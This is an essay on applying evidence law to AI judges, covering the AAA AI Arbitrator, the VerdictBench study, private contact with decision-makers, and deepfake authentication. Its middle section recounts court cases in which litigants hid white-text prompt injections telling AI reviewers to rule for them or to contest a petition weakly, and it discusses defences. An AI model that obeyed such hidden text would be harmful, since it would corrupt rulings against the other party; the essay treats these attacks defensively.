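# Evidence law as a design guide for AI systems that judge interested parties' claims

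## AI judges, interested parties and the rules of evidence

Evidence law is the set of rules courts use to settle disputed facts. It governs what material a court may consider, which side must produce it, and how sure the court must be before it acts. An AI judge is an AI system that decides a factual dispute, or drafts the decision, from material the parties supply. One such system is available for American commercial arbitration, and researchers are building others to settle disputes between online buyers and sellers.

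AI judges, like courts, get their material from the parties to a dispute. Each is an interested party, meaning that it gains or loses by the decision. It chooses which documents to hand over, words its own statements, and sometimes fabricates a document. The fact-finder (whoever decides what happened, whether a jury, a human judge, an arbitrator or an AI judge) has to work from this material. A system that answers questions well from an encyclopedia may do badly here, because encyclopedias aren't written to win a dispute.

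Courts have dealt for centuries with litigants who slant the facts in their favor, so their rules are an obvious place to look for help. But the rules developed around jurors, live witnesses, oaths and the threat of prison for perjury, and an AI judge usually has none of these. Some rules may be just as necessary without them, while others may be pointless or need a substitute for whatever they relied on.

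### An AI arbitrator for cases on paper

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a neutral private person settle their dispute, and a court will normally enforce the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body, opened a service called the AI Arbitrator. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service was trained on the association's own past awards and at first took only two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that there were over 1,500 of those awards. The service now takes other commercial cases too, still with two parties and no hearing. According to the association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, claims must be for money, and the service does not offer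 binding arbitration in California.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its public description of the service, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, together give this sequence:

1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the procedure, which is voluntary for both.
2. The claimant, then the respondent, then the claimant again submit statements, exhibits and legal authority, with ten business days for each turn. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
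3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
4. The AI writes an account of the whole case with a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties comment on it for the human arbitrator's benefit.
5. The AI analyses the key issues, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. After that the arbitrator may correct only slips of typing or calculation.

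Formally, a human arbitrator decides every case, as the association stresses. But under its rules both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, and the signed award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. An arbitrator with a finished draft and that timetable may well keep most of the draft. The parties see neither the draft nor the AI's analysis of the issues, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in either.

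The parties can check the summary, and this check is useful. The faults that the American Arbitration Association listed in July 2026 included a page that could wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement. But the check catches only misreadings, so it won't expose a contractor who submits a false invoice and then confirms that the system summarised it correctly.

The rules provide little help with false invoices. They require the parties to behave honestly, and the association may drop a case if someone does not. But they contain no test for whether a document is genuine, no ground for excluding one and no guidance on how much to believe it. The association or the human arbitrator decides what to do about matters the rules do not cover. Arbitrators have long worked without courtroom rules of evidence, so this gap is not unique to the AI service. It does mean that the AI's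 handling of a doubtful exhibit comes from its training and its developers' instructions.

The restriction to documents has a practical reason. In October 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* described the first cases as ones without live witnesses or complex factual issues. Documents-only cases still raise the question of whom to believe, because a construction file consists largely of things people wrote, such as letters, site diaries, invoices and statements prepared for the case. The writers may be mistaken or lying, just as live witnesses may be, and the other side gets no chance to question them. The difficulty will grow if the service expands. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to move eventually into consumer and employment disputes.

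The system has little track record. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm report, reports that it had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's figures for savings (cases 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper) come from testing before the launch and don't measure whether the drafts get the facts right.

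### Buyers, sellers and seventeen jurors

Research on online shopping disputes has more data. Some e-commerce platforms let volunteers act as jurors. Buyer and seller take turns submitting chat logs, photos and videos, then the volunteers vote and the majority decides. Recruiting the volunteers takes days per case, so platforms would like a machine to decide cases instead. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, published VerdictBench, a dataset of 6,000 real disputes from such a platform, each with the votes of 17 jurors. The average case has 14 images and about one video.

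Sellers won 62.6 percent of the cases. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers but gained no clear advantage from it. Sun and colleagues suggest that sellers, as professional merchants, know what the platform's conventions require and keep the records that prove it. That is plausible, though the cases alone cannot show whether sellers were also more often in the right.

The team then gave the disputes to a range of AI models and counted how often each agreed with the jurors. The best single model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 63.5 percent. A program that always answered "seller" would score about 62.6 percent over the whole dataset, because sellers won that share of the disputes. Models that could view the images and videos did slightly worse on average than models that read only the text (53.0 against 55.8 percent).

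The published averages also allow an estimate of where the errors fell. If the test cases divided between buyers and sellers as the whole dataset does, Gemini-3-Pro agreed with the jurors in roughly 82 percent of the cases that buyers won and only about 53 percent of those that sellers won, a heavy lean towards buyers, who submit more evidence. The cause may be the volume of evidence, a general bias towards consumers picked up in training, or a lack of knowledge of the platform's conventions. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores will soon be out of date, but an auditor would still want to check newer systems for the same lean.

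The team's system, CyberJurors, reached 72.9 percent. Each simulated juror works in four stages: it identifies what the dispute is about, selects and inspects the evidence likely to matter (separately for each side), compares the two sides' strongest points and contradictions, and votes. Seventeen such jurors then discuss the case for up to three rounds, using guidelines drawn from earlier verdicts. The team measured what each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time on a separate set of cases. The underlying model started at 54.2 percent. A statement of the platform's rules raised this to 58.8, staged reasoning to 64.1, repeated selection and inspection of evidence to 67.3, discussion among jurors to 70.2 and the guidelines from precedent to 72.5. Most of the gain therefore came from the procedure a single juror followed in handling the case, before discussion was added. The full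 panel requires about fourteen times as much text and image processing as Gemini-3-Pro alone. It also seems to have replaced one bias with another. Calculated the same way as above, it matched the jurors in about 82 percent of seller wins and 58 percent of buyer wins.

In all these figures, accuracy means agreement with the jurors' vote. In one dispute, the seller had a video of a vacuum cleaner charging normally before the sale, and the buyer had a video, made on receipt, showing the battery at 2 percent and a flashing light. The jurors sided with the buyer because the platform's conventions favour a buyer who reports a defect at once. Their vote decided who got the money, but VerdictBench has no verified answer to whether the vacuum cleaner worked when it left the seller.

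### How a common-law trial handles facts

An invented dispute of the same sort will help explain the legal terms. A buyer wants $400 back for a camera. The buyer says the camera was already broken when the seller packed it, and offers a photo that the buyer says shows it in undisturbed packing. The seller denies the camera was broken.

In the common-law tradition, which covers England, the United States and many other countries, an item must meet several conditions before it can influence the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that the item must be relevant. Under Rule 401 of the United States Federal Rules of Evidence, it must tend to make some fact more or less probable than it would be without the item. The buyer's photo easily meets this condition, but the seller's favourite colour does not. The fact must also matter to the legal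 claim. If the buyer can get the money back only for a camera that was broken before dispatch, evidence that the buyer disliked the camera's menus does not matter, even if it is true.

Relevant evidence is normally admissible, meaning that the fact-finder may consider it, unless a specific rule excludes it. The best-known exclusionary rule covers hearsay, a statement made outside the proceeding and offered to prove that it is true. Suppose the buyer reports that a neighbour said the box looked untouched. The remark is relevant because people do not usually say such things for no reason, but an American court would generally refuse to accept it as proof that the box was untouched unless the neighbour testified.

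Once an item of evidence is admitted, the fact-finder must decide its weight, meaning how much it should change belief. In a jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jury weighs what is admitted, ideally without ever hearing of the excluded items. The law has many rules about admissibility but few about weight, which it mostly leaves to common sense.

The standard way of making weight precise is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The legal scholar Richard Lempert's example, which the encyclopedia retells, has blood of type A at the scene of a crime and a suspect with the same type. If the suspect is guilty, the blood is certain to be type A. If the suspect is innocent, the chance of type A is the share of the suspect population that has it, say one half. So

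1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2

and the match doubles the odds of guilt, whatever they were before. With a rarer type, found in a quarter of people, the ratio would be 4. A ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence changes nothing.

Critics point out that for most evidence nobody has the figures needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Even with blood types, someone must choose which population to count, and the result may differ between a town's residents, an airport's passengers and a prison's inmates. The ratio is still useful for thinking about interested parties, because using it means considering what they would have produced if the claim were false. If a party would have produced the same item whether or not the claim was true, the item has a ratio of 1, no matter how vivid it is.

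Continental European legal systems, where professional judges play a larger part in finding the facts, exclude less evidence than common-law systems do. They are closer to free proof, a system that admits all relevant evidence and lets the fact-finder weigh it without fixed rules. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham advocated a similar system for the common law two centuries ago. Courts can work with fewer exclusionary rules than the common law has chosen to adopt.

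### Which rules are worth copying

The idea of applying evidence law to AI first came up in work on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Cullen O'Keefe's *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* points out that trials are also high-stakes arguments before fallible human judges, and that lawyers have learned over a long time which kinds of argument mislead them. O'Keefe proposed that researchers could use the rules of exclusion as a list of arguments to watch for. They could also build the rules into the debate, either by training the debaters not to use certain arguments or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

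One reader objected that nobody had shown that the rules evolved towards truth. They may have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal, that the very low bar for relevance fits that goal, and that the law pursues most of its other aims elsewhere, for instance through time limits on lawsuits. This is a fair description of the rules' purpose, but it does not answer the second half of the objection, because rules designed to find the truth can still fail to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no strong empirical basis for believing that exclusionary rules improve accuracy overall. Centuries of use do not provide one, since courts seldom find out afterwards which verdicts were wrong.

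Another commenter on O'Keefe's post thought the lessons useful but warned that evidence law is specialised to questions of criminal guilt. That is overstated, since the Federal Rules also govern civil suits. A more serious obstacle here is that in debate AI systems argue before a human, whereas an AI arbitrator hears arguments from humans. A list of arguments that fool people is directly useful in debate, but someone has to test whether the same arguments fool an AI judge.

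So it matters why each rule exists, and the reasons differ in how well they travel.

Some rules respond to the parties' incentives to mislead. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen warned that admitting hearsay would "open a wide door to fraud". The evidence scholar Dale Nance sees many exclusions as making lawyers bring the best evidence they can reasonably get. A lawyer who cannot use a second-hand report, for example, has to find the witness. Replacing the jury with software does not remove these incentives and may strengthen them. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator as a planning tool that gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision. Quinn Emanuel report that it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A party can legitimately use the tool to decide whether to settle, but it can also test its file,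 adjust it and test it again before the other side has seen anything. Litigants have never been able to rehearse before the jury that will decide their case.

Other rules guard against weaknesses of the fact-finder. On a traditional account, courts began excluding some kinds of evidence because untrained jurors give them too much weight. Historians doubt that this explains all the rules, and the legal theorist Frederick Schauer argues that professional judges have many of the same failings and are also overconfident. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI judge has these failings. It may lack some of them, and it may have weaknesses unknown in jurors, such as following an instruction hidden in an exhibit.

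Privileges are a clear example of a rule with an aim other than truth. A court refuses to hear what a client told a lawyer so that clients will speak freely to lawyers, even though it knowingly gives up good information. That reason applies however skilled an AI judge is. A designer who keeps the privilege accepts some wrong decisions to protect that openness, as the court does.

Finally, some rules depend on the courtroom. The usual objection to hearsay is that the speaker is not present, has not sworn to tell the truth and cannot face cross-examination, which is questioning by the side that the testimony hurts. In a case decided only on documents, this is true of everybody, so applying the hearsay rule literally would exclude everything in the file.

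A single rule often has several of these reasons behind it, as hearsay does, and part of it may carry over while the rest does not. A designer can take a rule apart with four questions, which make up a transfer test:

1. What error does the rule prevent?
2. Where does that error come from?
3. Does an AI judge share it?
4. If the rule relies on some courtroom support that is missing, what could replace it?

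Federal Rule 404 shows how the questions work. It bars evidence of a person's character when it is used to show that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. In the camera dispute, it would stop the seller from arguing that the buyer has made dubious refund claims before and so is probably making one now. One error the rule prevents is overreaction, since a fact-finder who learns of a bad record may stop looking at the photo. That error comes from the fact-finder's psychology, and an AI judge may or may not share it. An auditor can check by running the same file with and without the refund history, then comparing the shift in the judge's assessment with how well such histories predict false claims. A large platform may have the data to do this, unlike a court. No courtroom support is missing, so the fourth question hardly arises. If the AI judge gives the history its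 proper weight, this reason for the rule no longer applies. The other reason is that it is wrong to decide against people on their reputation when the question is what they did this time. That objection applies even to a perfectly calibrated judge, and the platform has to decide for itself whether to honour it.

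## Keeping hidden instructions and private messages out of the record

Courts settle what counts as evidence by keeping a record, the material that the decision may rest on and that every party can see. An AI judge also needs a record before it can weigh the evidence, and its designer has to make sure that the judge does not follow any instructions a party puts in the record.

### Why courts forbid private contact with the decision-maker

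In law, an ex parte communication is contact with a judge or juror that the other side cannot see. Courts generally forbid it in contested cases. It is unfair, and it makes decisions less accurate because the other side can't correct a message it hasn't seen. In the camera dispute, suppose the seller privately tells the platform that this buyer has returned four other cameras this year. If those returns belong to another customer with the same name, the buyer could quickly correct the mistake, but only after learning of the message. A claim that the other side has read and not contradicted therefore deserves slightly more trust than a private one.

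A private message can do harm even when it doesn't come from a party. NCSC's *Replacing Deliberating Juror Cure for Outside Contact* describes a fraud trial, United States v. Elbaz, in which a juror overheard a stranger in a drugstore disparaging the defendant. The juror later realised that the remarks had changed his vote from acquittal to guilty and told the judge, who replaced him with an alternate. The defence could not have answered the remarks because it did not know about them.

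American courts deal with this difficulty by assuming that a private communication with a juror about a pending case caused harm unless someone shows that it did not. Under the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in Remmer v. United States, any such communication is "presumptively prejudicial", as NAAG, the association of American attorneys general, explains. This presumption decided one appeal before the New Mexico Supreme Court, in which a trial judge had spoken privately to a juror less than an hour before a unanimous conviction. The conviction did not stand because the state could not show that the conversation was harmless.

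An AI judge with a web search tool can easily find a page about one of the parties and rely on it without disclosing it. The designer can switch off search, which removes a useful check on what the parties say, or put every page the system retrieves into the record and give both sides time to reply.

### White text in a Connecticut motion

Parties have also found a way to send private messages inside documents they file openly. In prompt injection, text is placed in submitted material, and an AI system may take that text as an instruction instead of as evidence. If the text is invisible on the page, neither the opponent nor the human judge will see it.

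Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, in the Connecticut Superior Court, was the first American court decision to punish this. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the company in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. He asked for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded as the rules require, and the chief clerk refused.

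Elliott tried again on July 24, 2026, the date given in the court's order, which Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes at length. The new motion contained instructions in three-point white type on the white page, telling any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing and ensure that the clerk's refusal was corrected. The instructions appeared below the heading and again at the end. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

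Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text himself, without software. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), he was working through the file on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in two of the filings and looked closer. On July 31 he ordered Elliott to explain the text at a hearing on August 4 and warned against concealing anything further. Elliott then hid a line of nonsense in one filing. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott hid a greeting in another filing and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip in a third.

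At the hearing, Elliott described the original instruction as a citizen's audit of whether the court was using AI, and the later messages as jokes. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes a later email in which Elliott defended the audit, arguing that the instruction would reveal an AI system if the court had one and would never be discovered if it didn't. This argument omits the dangerous possibility that an AI system follows the instruction and nobody notices. Elliott also didn't need to request a favourable result to find out whether the court was using AI. Spader did not believe the explanation.

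The hidden text affected no ruling, because the court did not use AI to review filings. According to Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, Spader did use AI to translate a foreign judgment and check legal authorities while preparing the sanctions decision. He held that the attempt was wrong even though it failed, just as a concealed lie is wrong even if its intended victim never reads it. He mainly compared the hidden text to ex parte communication. A filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, so both must get the same message. Spader asked readers to consider how improper it would be for a party to have an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial.

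Connecticut already had a court rule on AI, but it required people to verify what AI tools produce for them. Spader observed that a rule aimed at unreliable output does not cover someone who corrupts the input. An audit of an AI judge can have the same gap if it tests only uncorrupted files, because a good score on thousands of them does not show how the system handles a corrupted one.

On August 6 Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, but paid no fine and may continue the lawsuit. The law firm Alston & Bird expects the paper requirement to prevent further injections, which it regards as an inherently digital tactic. Elliott pointed out to 404 Media that a clerk may scan a paper filing, and that pale grey lettering could survive the scan. Paper therefore offers less protection when a model reads the scan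 than when a judge reads the paper.

### A Brazilian petition and the assistant that flagged it

The foreign judgment that Spader translated came from a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, on May 12, 2026. A worker was claiming about R$842,500 after three years of unregistered employment. Lerer recounts in *When Text Became a Weapon* that the worker's petition contained white text with instructions for any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other command.

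This court did use an AI assistant, Galileu, which reads filings and helps judges draft decisions. The regional labour court that developed Galileu issued a statement about the case, which AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) reproduces in translation. According to the statement, Galileu detected the hidden passage, showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details, and kept the passage out of its processing. Galileu did not characterise the lawyers' conduct or suggest a penalty. The judge examined the passage himself before deciding what to do.

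Accounts differ on whose AI the lawyers were trying to influence. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, describe the text as an attempt to manipulate Galileu. Its wording better fits an AI used by the defendant's lawyer, since the defendant is the one who contests a petition and the lawyer might well use AI to draft the reply. According to the ruling, in the translation Zeller quotes in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the lawyers meant to affect any AI "used by the opposing party or by the court itself". The defendant never answered the claim or came to the hearing, so Galileu may have been the only AI system to read the text.

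The court fined the two lawyers who signed the petition 10 percent of the value of the claim, about $16,500, and referred them to the bar. It did not fine the worker, reasoning that drafting a petition is the lawyer's job. It then upheld part of the worker's claim. The lawyers' misconduct did not determine whether the worker had been employed.

More Brazilian cases followed. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records one from Bahia in July, which Galileu again detected. In September two justices of the Supreme Federal Court voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first such case. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", and that one of the justices, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI for his votes. On October 1, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por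 uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported a fine of R$5,000 for a lawyer defending someone accused over the attacks of January 8, 2023. Because these cases include only attempts that were caught, they can't be used to estimate how many succeeded.

### Keeping evidence apart from instructions

The ban on private contact applies in full to AI judges. It prevents decisions based on something the other side had no chance to answer, and an AI judge is as vulnerable to that error as a juror is.

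The ban matters even more for an AI judge. A juror who finds the words "rule for the plaintiff" in an exhibit does not feel bound to obey them, and would probably think worse of the plaintiff. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as one continuous text, and Bush and Gray stress that no firm boundary inside the model separates the two. Concealed instructions sometimes sway AI judges. CNJ (2026), a technical note on the Brazilian courts' AI security programme, describes this risk as inherent in models that process material from the parties.

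The law firm Jones Walker observes that the Connecticut attempt failed because no AI was reading, and the Brazilian one because the system had a built-in inspection. An AI judge always reads what the parties submit, so its designer can rely only on inspection and similar measures.

One such measure is to let the model see only what a person would see. The system can convert each page to an image and read the words from that or, as Bush and Gray recommend, extract the file's text and compare it with the visible page. Both methods also affect some harmless material. Scanned documents often carry an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and accessible documents may contain hidden tags for screen-reading software. Bush and Gray therefore treat a mismatch as a reason for human review, not automatic rejection. A system that reads from images will also misread some words, especially in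 poor scans, and someone must decide how faint lettering can be before it counts as invisible. A file's hidden data may also be good evidence, for instance of when a photo was taken. A party who wants to rely on it can say so on the visible page, where the opponent can dispute it.

Comparing the two versions of a document can reveal hidden text that a search for suspicious commands would miss. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1 percent of which contained hidden injections. More than 90 percent of those injections were false facts, such as invented skills and jobs, rather than commands to the screening software. In a refund dispute, a hidden statement that a repair shop had confirmed the fault would be as improper as a hidden command, and perhaps more persuasive.

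The operator can also show every party exactly what the model received. The AI Arbitrator's summary check shows them only a summary the model wrote, which a hidden instruction may already have shaped. The full input for a construction claim could run to thousands of pages, and a buyer without a lawyer won't read a transcript of every exhibit. Marking the places where the model's version differs from the visible page would make the check manageable. The parties then need time to respond, which slows the case. There is also a good argument for disclosing the operator's own instructions, since American judges instruct juries in open court. Parties who know the instructions can tailor their files to them, but they can also object when an instruction misstates the rules.

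A model may follow instructions even in visible text, so the system should present everything the parties submit as quoted material, labelled with its source, and tell the model to treat it as evidence or argument. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but Bush and Gray warn that no current technique reliably stops a determined attack inside the model. The designer should assume that some attacks will get through and limit the damage, for example by not letting the model that reads the exhibits release money or alter the file.

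Going further and deleting anything that looks like a command would destroy evidence. Contracts are full of commands, and the deciding evidence in a construction case may be a letter telling the builder to ignore the earlier drawings. Parties also routinely ask judges to do things. Spader noted that Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words. A visible request is an ordinary argument, and the AI judge should weigh it like any other.

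Finally, the system should log anything irregular and tell both sides about it. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion, but said it had noticed and ignored the injected text only after the reporters asked about a prompt injection. In a court, failing to disclose this would be a fault even if the ruling was correct, because the opponent and the human judge would have learned nothing about the text. A model's own account also isn't good proof that the text had no influence. An operator can check by removing the text and running the case again, several times if the answers vary. No court can do this with a jury, which is partly why the law has to presume harm. An AI judge's operator can start from the same presumption and set the tainted decision aside, then run this test.

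Alerting the fact-finder to hidden text may prejudice them against the party who filed the document. ChatGPT's output, for example, included a comment that the hidden text raised a concern about credibility. Hidden text sometimes should raise that concern, but the person who files a document often did not write it. A buyer may submit a seller's invoice without knowing that it contains hidden text. Galileu's alert is a good model because it described what was in the document and left the judge to decide who was to blame.

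## Checking that a document, image or recording is genuine

An exhibit that both parties can see and that hides no instructions may still be a fake. Courts guard against this by requiring authentication, which means that whoever offers an item must show that it is what they say it is. If the buyer in the camera dispute made the photo with an image generator, or took it after a week of using the camera, it proves nothing about the camera's condition at dispatch. *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes a comparable example from the 1972 official notes to the federal rules, in which a letter that seems to come from someone can't prove that the person admitted anything unless the person wrote or authorised it.

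### What courts ask for

Federal Rule 901 requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. This evidence usually comes from a witness with knowledge of the item. The buyer, for instance, would testify that they took the photo when they opened the box. The item's distinctive features can also be enough. For a machine's output, evidence that the process gives accurate results can be enough too.

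Rule 902 lists items that need no witness to show they are genuine, including newspapers and public records with a seal and signature. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026), the list also covers records generated by an electronic process and data copied from a device. For both, a written certificate replaces the witness.

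A party may also show the chain of custody, an account of who held the item between the event and the courtroom. This matters most for items with no distinctive features. Bags of white powder look alike, so the prosecution shows who held the bag from the arrest to the laboratory. For a digital file, the chain covers the device that recorded it, the people who copied it and any software that changed it. When photo and video evidence was new, judges often asked for negatives or scrutinised timestamps, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025).

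A court can admit a recording even when almost nothing is known about its origin, as the Iowa Supreme Court confirmed on October 9, 2026 in State v. Amyda. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the case. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never recovered the device that made it and could not trace the file. The woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough to authenticate the video under Iowa's version of Rule 901, and that the prosecution did not need a witness who had seen the abuse or operated the camera.

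### The two thresholds in Rule 104

Rule 104 sets two thresholds for the preliminary questions a judge settles before the jury hears an item, and "enough to support a finding" is the lower one. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, sets out both in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Under Rule 104(a), the judge must personally find the preliminary fact more likely than not. Under Rule 104(b), the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not. Authentication normally falls under the lower threshold.

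Suppose a judge thinks the buyer's photo is 40 percent likely to be genuine. The judge would exclude it under the higher threshold, but would admit it under the lower one as long as a sensible juror could believe the buyer. The jurors would then decide for themselves whether it is genuine. The lower threshold makes sense when someone else will examine the item closely later.

In August 2026 the federal judiciary published a proposal to amend Rule 104 for public comment. It would write the more-likely-than-not standard, which now rests on a 1987 Supreme Court decision, into Rule 104(a). It would also remove "conditional relevance" from Rule 104(b). This is the idea that some evidence matters only if a further fact is true, as a letter may matter only if its supposed author wrote it. The law professor Ronald Allen argued in 1992 that all evidence is like this, because some intermediate premise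 always connects it to the dispute. The committee agreed, and added that some courts had confused such conditions with ordinary requirements for admissibility and applied the wrong threshold. Under the proposed text, evidence is relevant if the fact-finder could reasonably find that it meets Rule 401.

The amendment would leave authentication largely unchanged, because Rule 901 sets its own low standard and the new sentence in Rule 104(a) doesn't apply where another rule provides otherwise. The proposal also allows a court to rely on common knowledge in deciding what is relevant. The committee's example is a fire that may have started in stored fertiliser. Jurors in a farming area probably know that ammonium nitrate explodes, while city jurors may need proof. An AI judge will probably know this wherever the case arises, but the parties can't tell what else it assumes. Its operator can have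 it list the background facts it relied on, so that either side can dispute them.

### A draft rule for deepfakes

The same committee has been working on a rule for deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. The working draft of Rule 901(c), which Furman reproduces, divides the work between the parties:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. Saying "deepfake" is not enough.
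2. If the challenger does that, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.
3. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

The challenger must normally give notice before trial, and the rule would cover the items that Rule 902 exempts from needing a witness.

The big change is the higher threshold in step two. The draft's explanatory note justifies it on two grounds, that anyone can now make a deepfake with little effort or expense and that jurors find deepfakes harder to spot. A witness with knowledge would no longer ordinarily be enough, since a deepfake may fool the witness too. At present, a party whose video is credibly challenged can call someone who recognises the people in it. But a good deepfake also shows recognisable people, so this testimony does little to distinguish a real video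 from a fake. A federal court in Virginia admitted a video on witness testimony despite a credible deepfake challenge, and Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, said the new rule would change that result.

At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how a challenger could produce the evidence that step one demands if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra replied that the evidence could come from the circumstances around the file, such as the device it was found on. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his later list of eight facts that might support a challenge: missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits or compression marks, a missing original file, gaps in custody, audio glitches, the offering party's known use of AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa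 points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the item itself.

Putting the burden on the challenger works better in court than on a shopping platform. An American litigant can usually demand the original file from the other side before trial. A seller in a refund dispute may see only a compressed copy of the buyer's photo, without the metadata that could reveal a suspicious timestamp. A platform that adopts this rule should therefore keep the original file and let both parties inspect it.

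There is little evidence yet on how often the problem arises. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges, and 931 (45 percent) replied. Fifteen of them, or 1.6 percent, said that a litigant had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of the 15 had seen this once. Among judges who had not met such a challenge, 82 percent said they would want some initial showing before looking into one, as the draft requires.

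A fake that fooled everyone would not appear in these figures. One judge mentioned in a reply an informant who had given the government fabricated audiovisual material. According to Brinsa, a person was indicted in Texas based on that material, and the government later dropped the case without saying why. The fabrication was revealed in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a fake can lead to an indictment when no one challenges it.

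The committee is split over whether to act. Opponents say that courts have always dealt with forgery, that offering a deepfake as evidence is already a crime, and that the rule might encourage groundless challenges and force the government to hire experts routinely. Supporters answer that deepfakes are easier to make and harder to detect than old-fashioned forgeries, and more persuasive because they are recordings. They also worry about delay, since even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028.

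The committee took advice from technologists and lawyers at a meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026, instead of publishing its draft rule on deepfakes. Five days later, Brinsa still described the rule as an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, which also includes Rule 707, a proposal on openly AI-generated evidence. An operator who wants a standard for deepfakes can borrow from the draft, but a finished federal rule is unlikely soon.

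### How well people and machines spot fakes

Authentication has always relied on people examining an item and judging whether it is genuine. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports a study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, which suggests that people's judgment is now close to worthless when they have only the item to go on.

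| Medium | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |

Legal training made no difference to accuracy. Confidence was also a poor guide, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Doing the task made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. So a court can't solve the problem by giving the decision to a judge instead of a jury, or by believing whoever seems most confident.

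The study used 28 items across four media, or about seven for each, so the result for any one medium may depend heavily on which items the researchers chose. The task was also harder than many real ones, such as the Iowa case, where the woman could compare the video with her own bedroom and clothes. The study is evidence against judging a file by its appearance, but people may still be able to judge it by what else they know.

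An AI judge may be no better than people at spotting fakes. The study tested only people. In VerdictBench, seeing the images and videos did not help models on average, but the benchmark measured whole verdicts, not the ability to spot fakes. The experts who have commented on detection software are pessimistic. Capra told the committee in May that even the companies developing AI tools had found no reliable way to detect what those tools fabricate. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the October meeting she doubted that any scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. Anderson works on labelling the origin of AI content, which matters more if detection fails, but she is also well placed to know.

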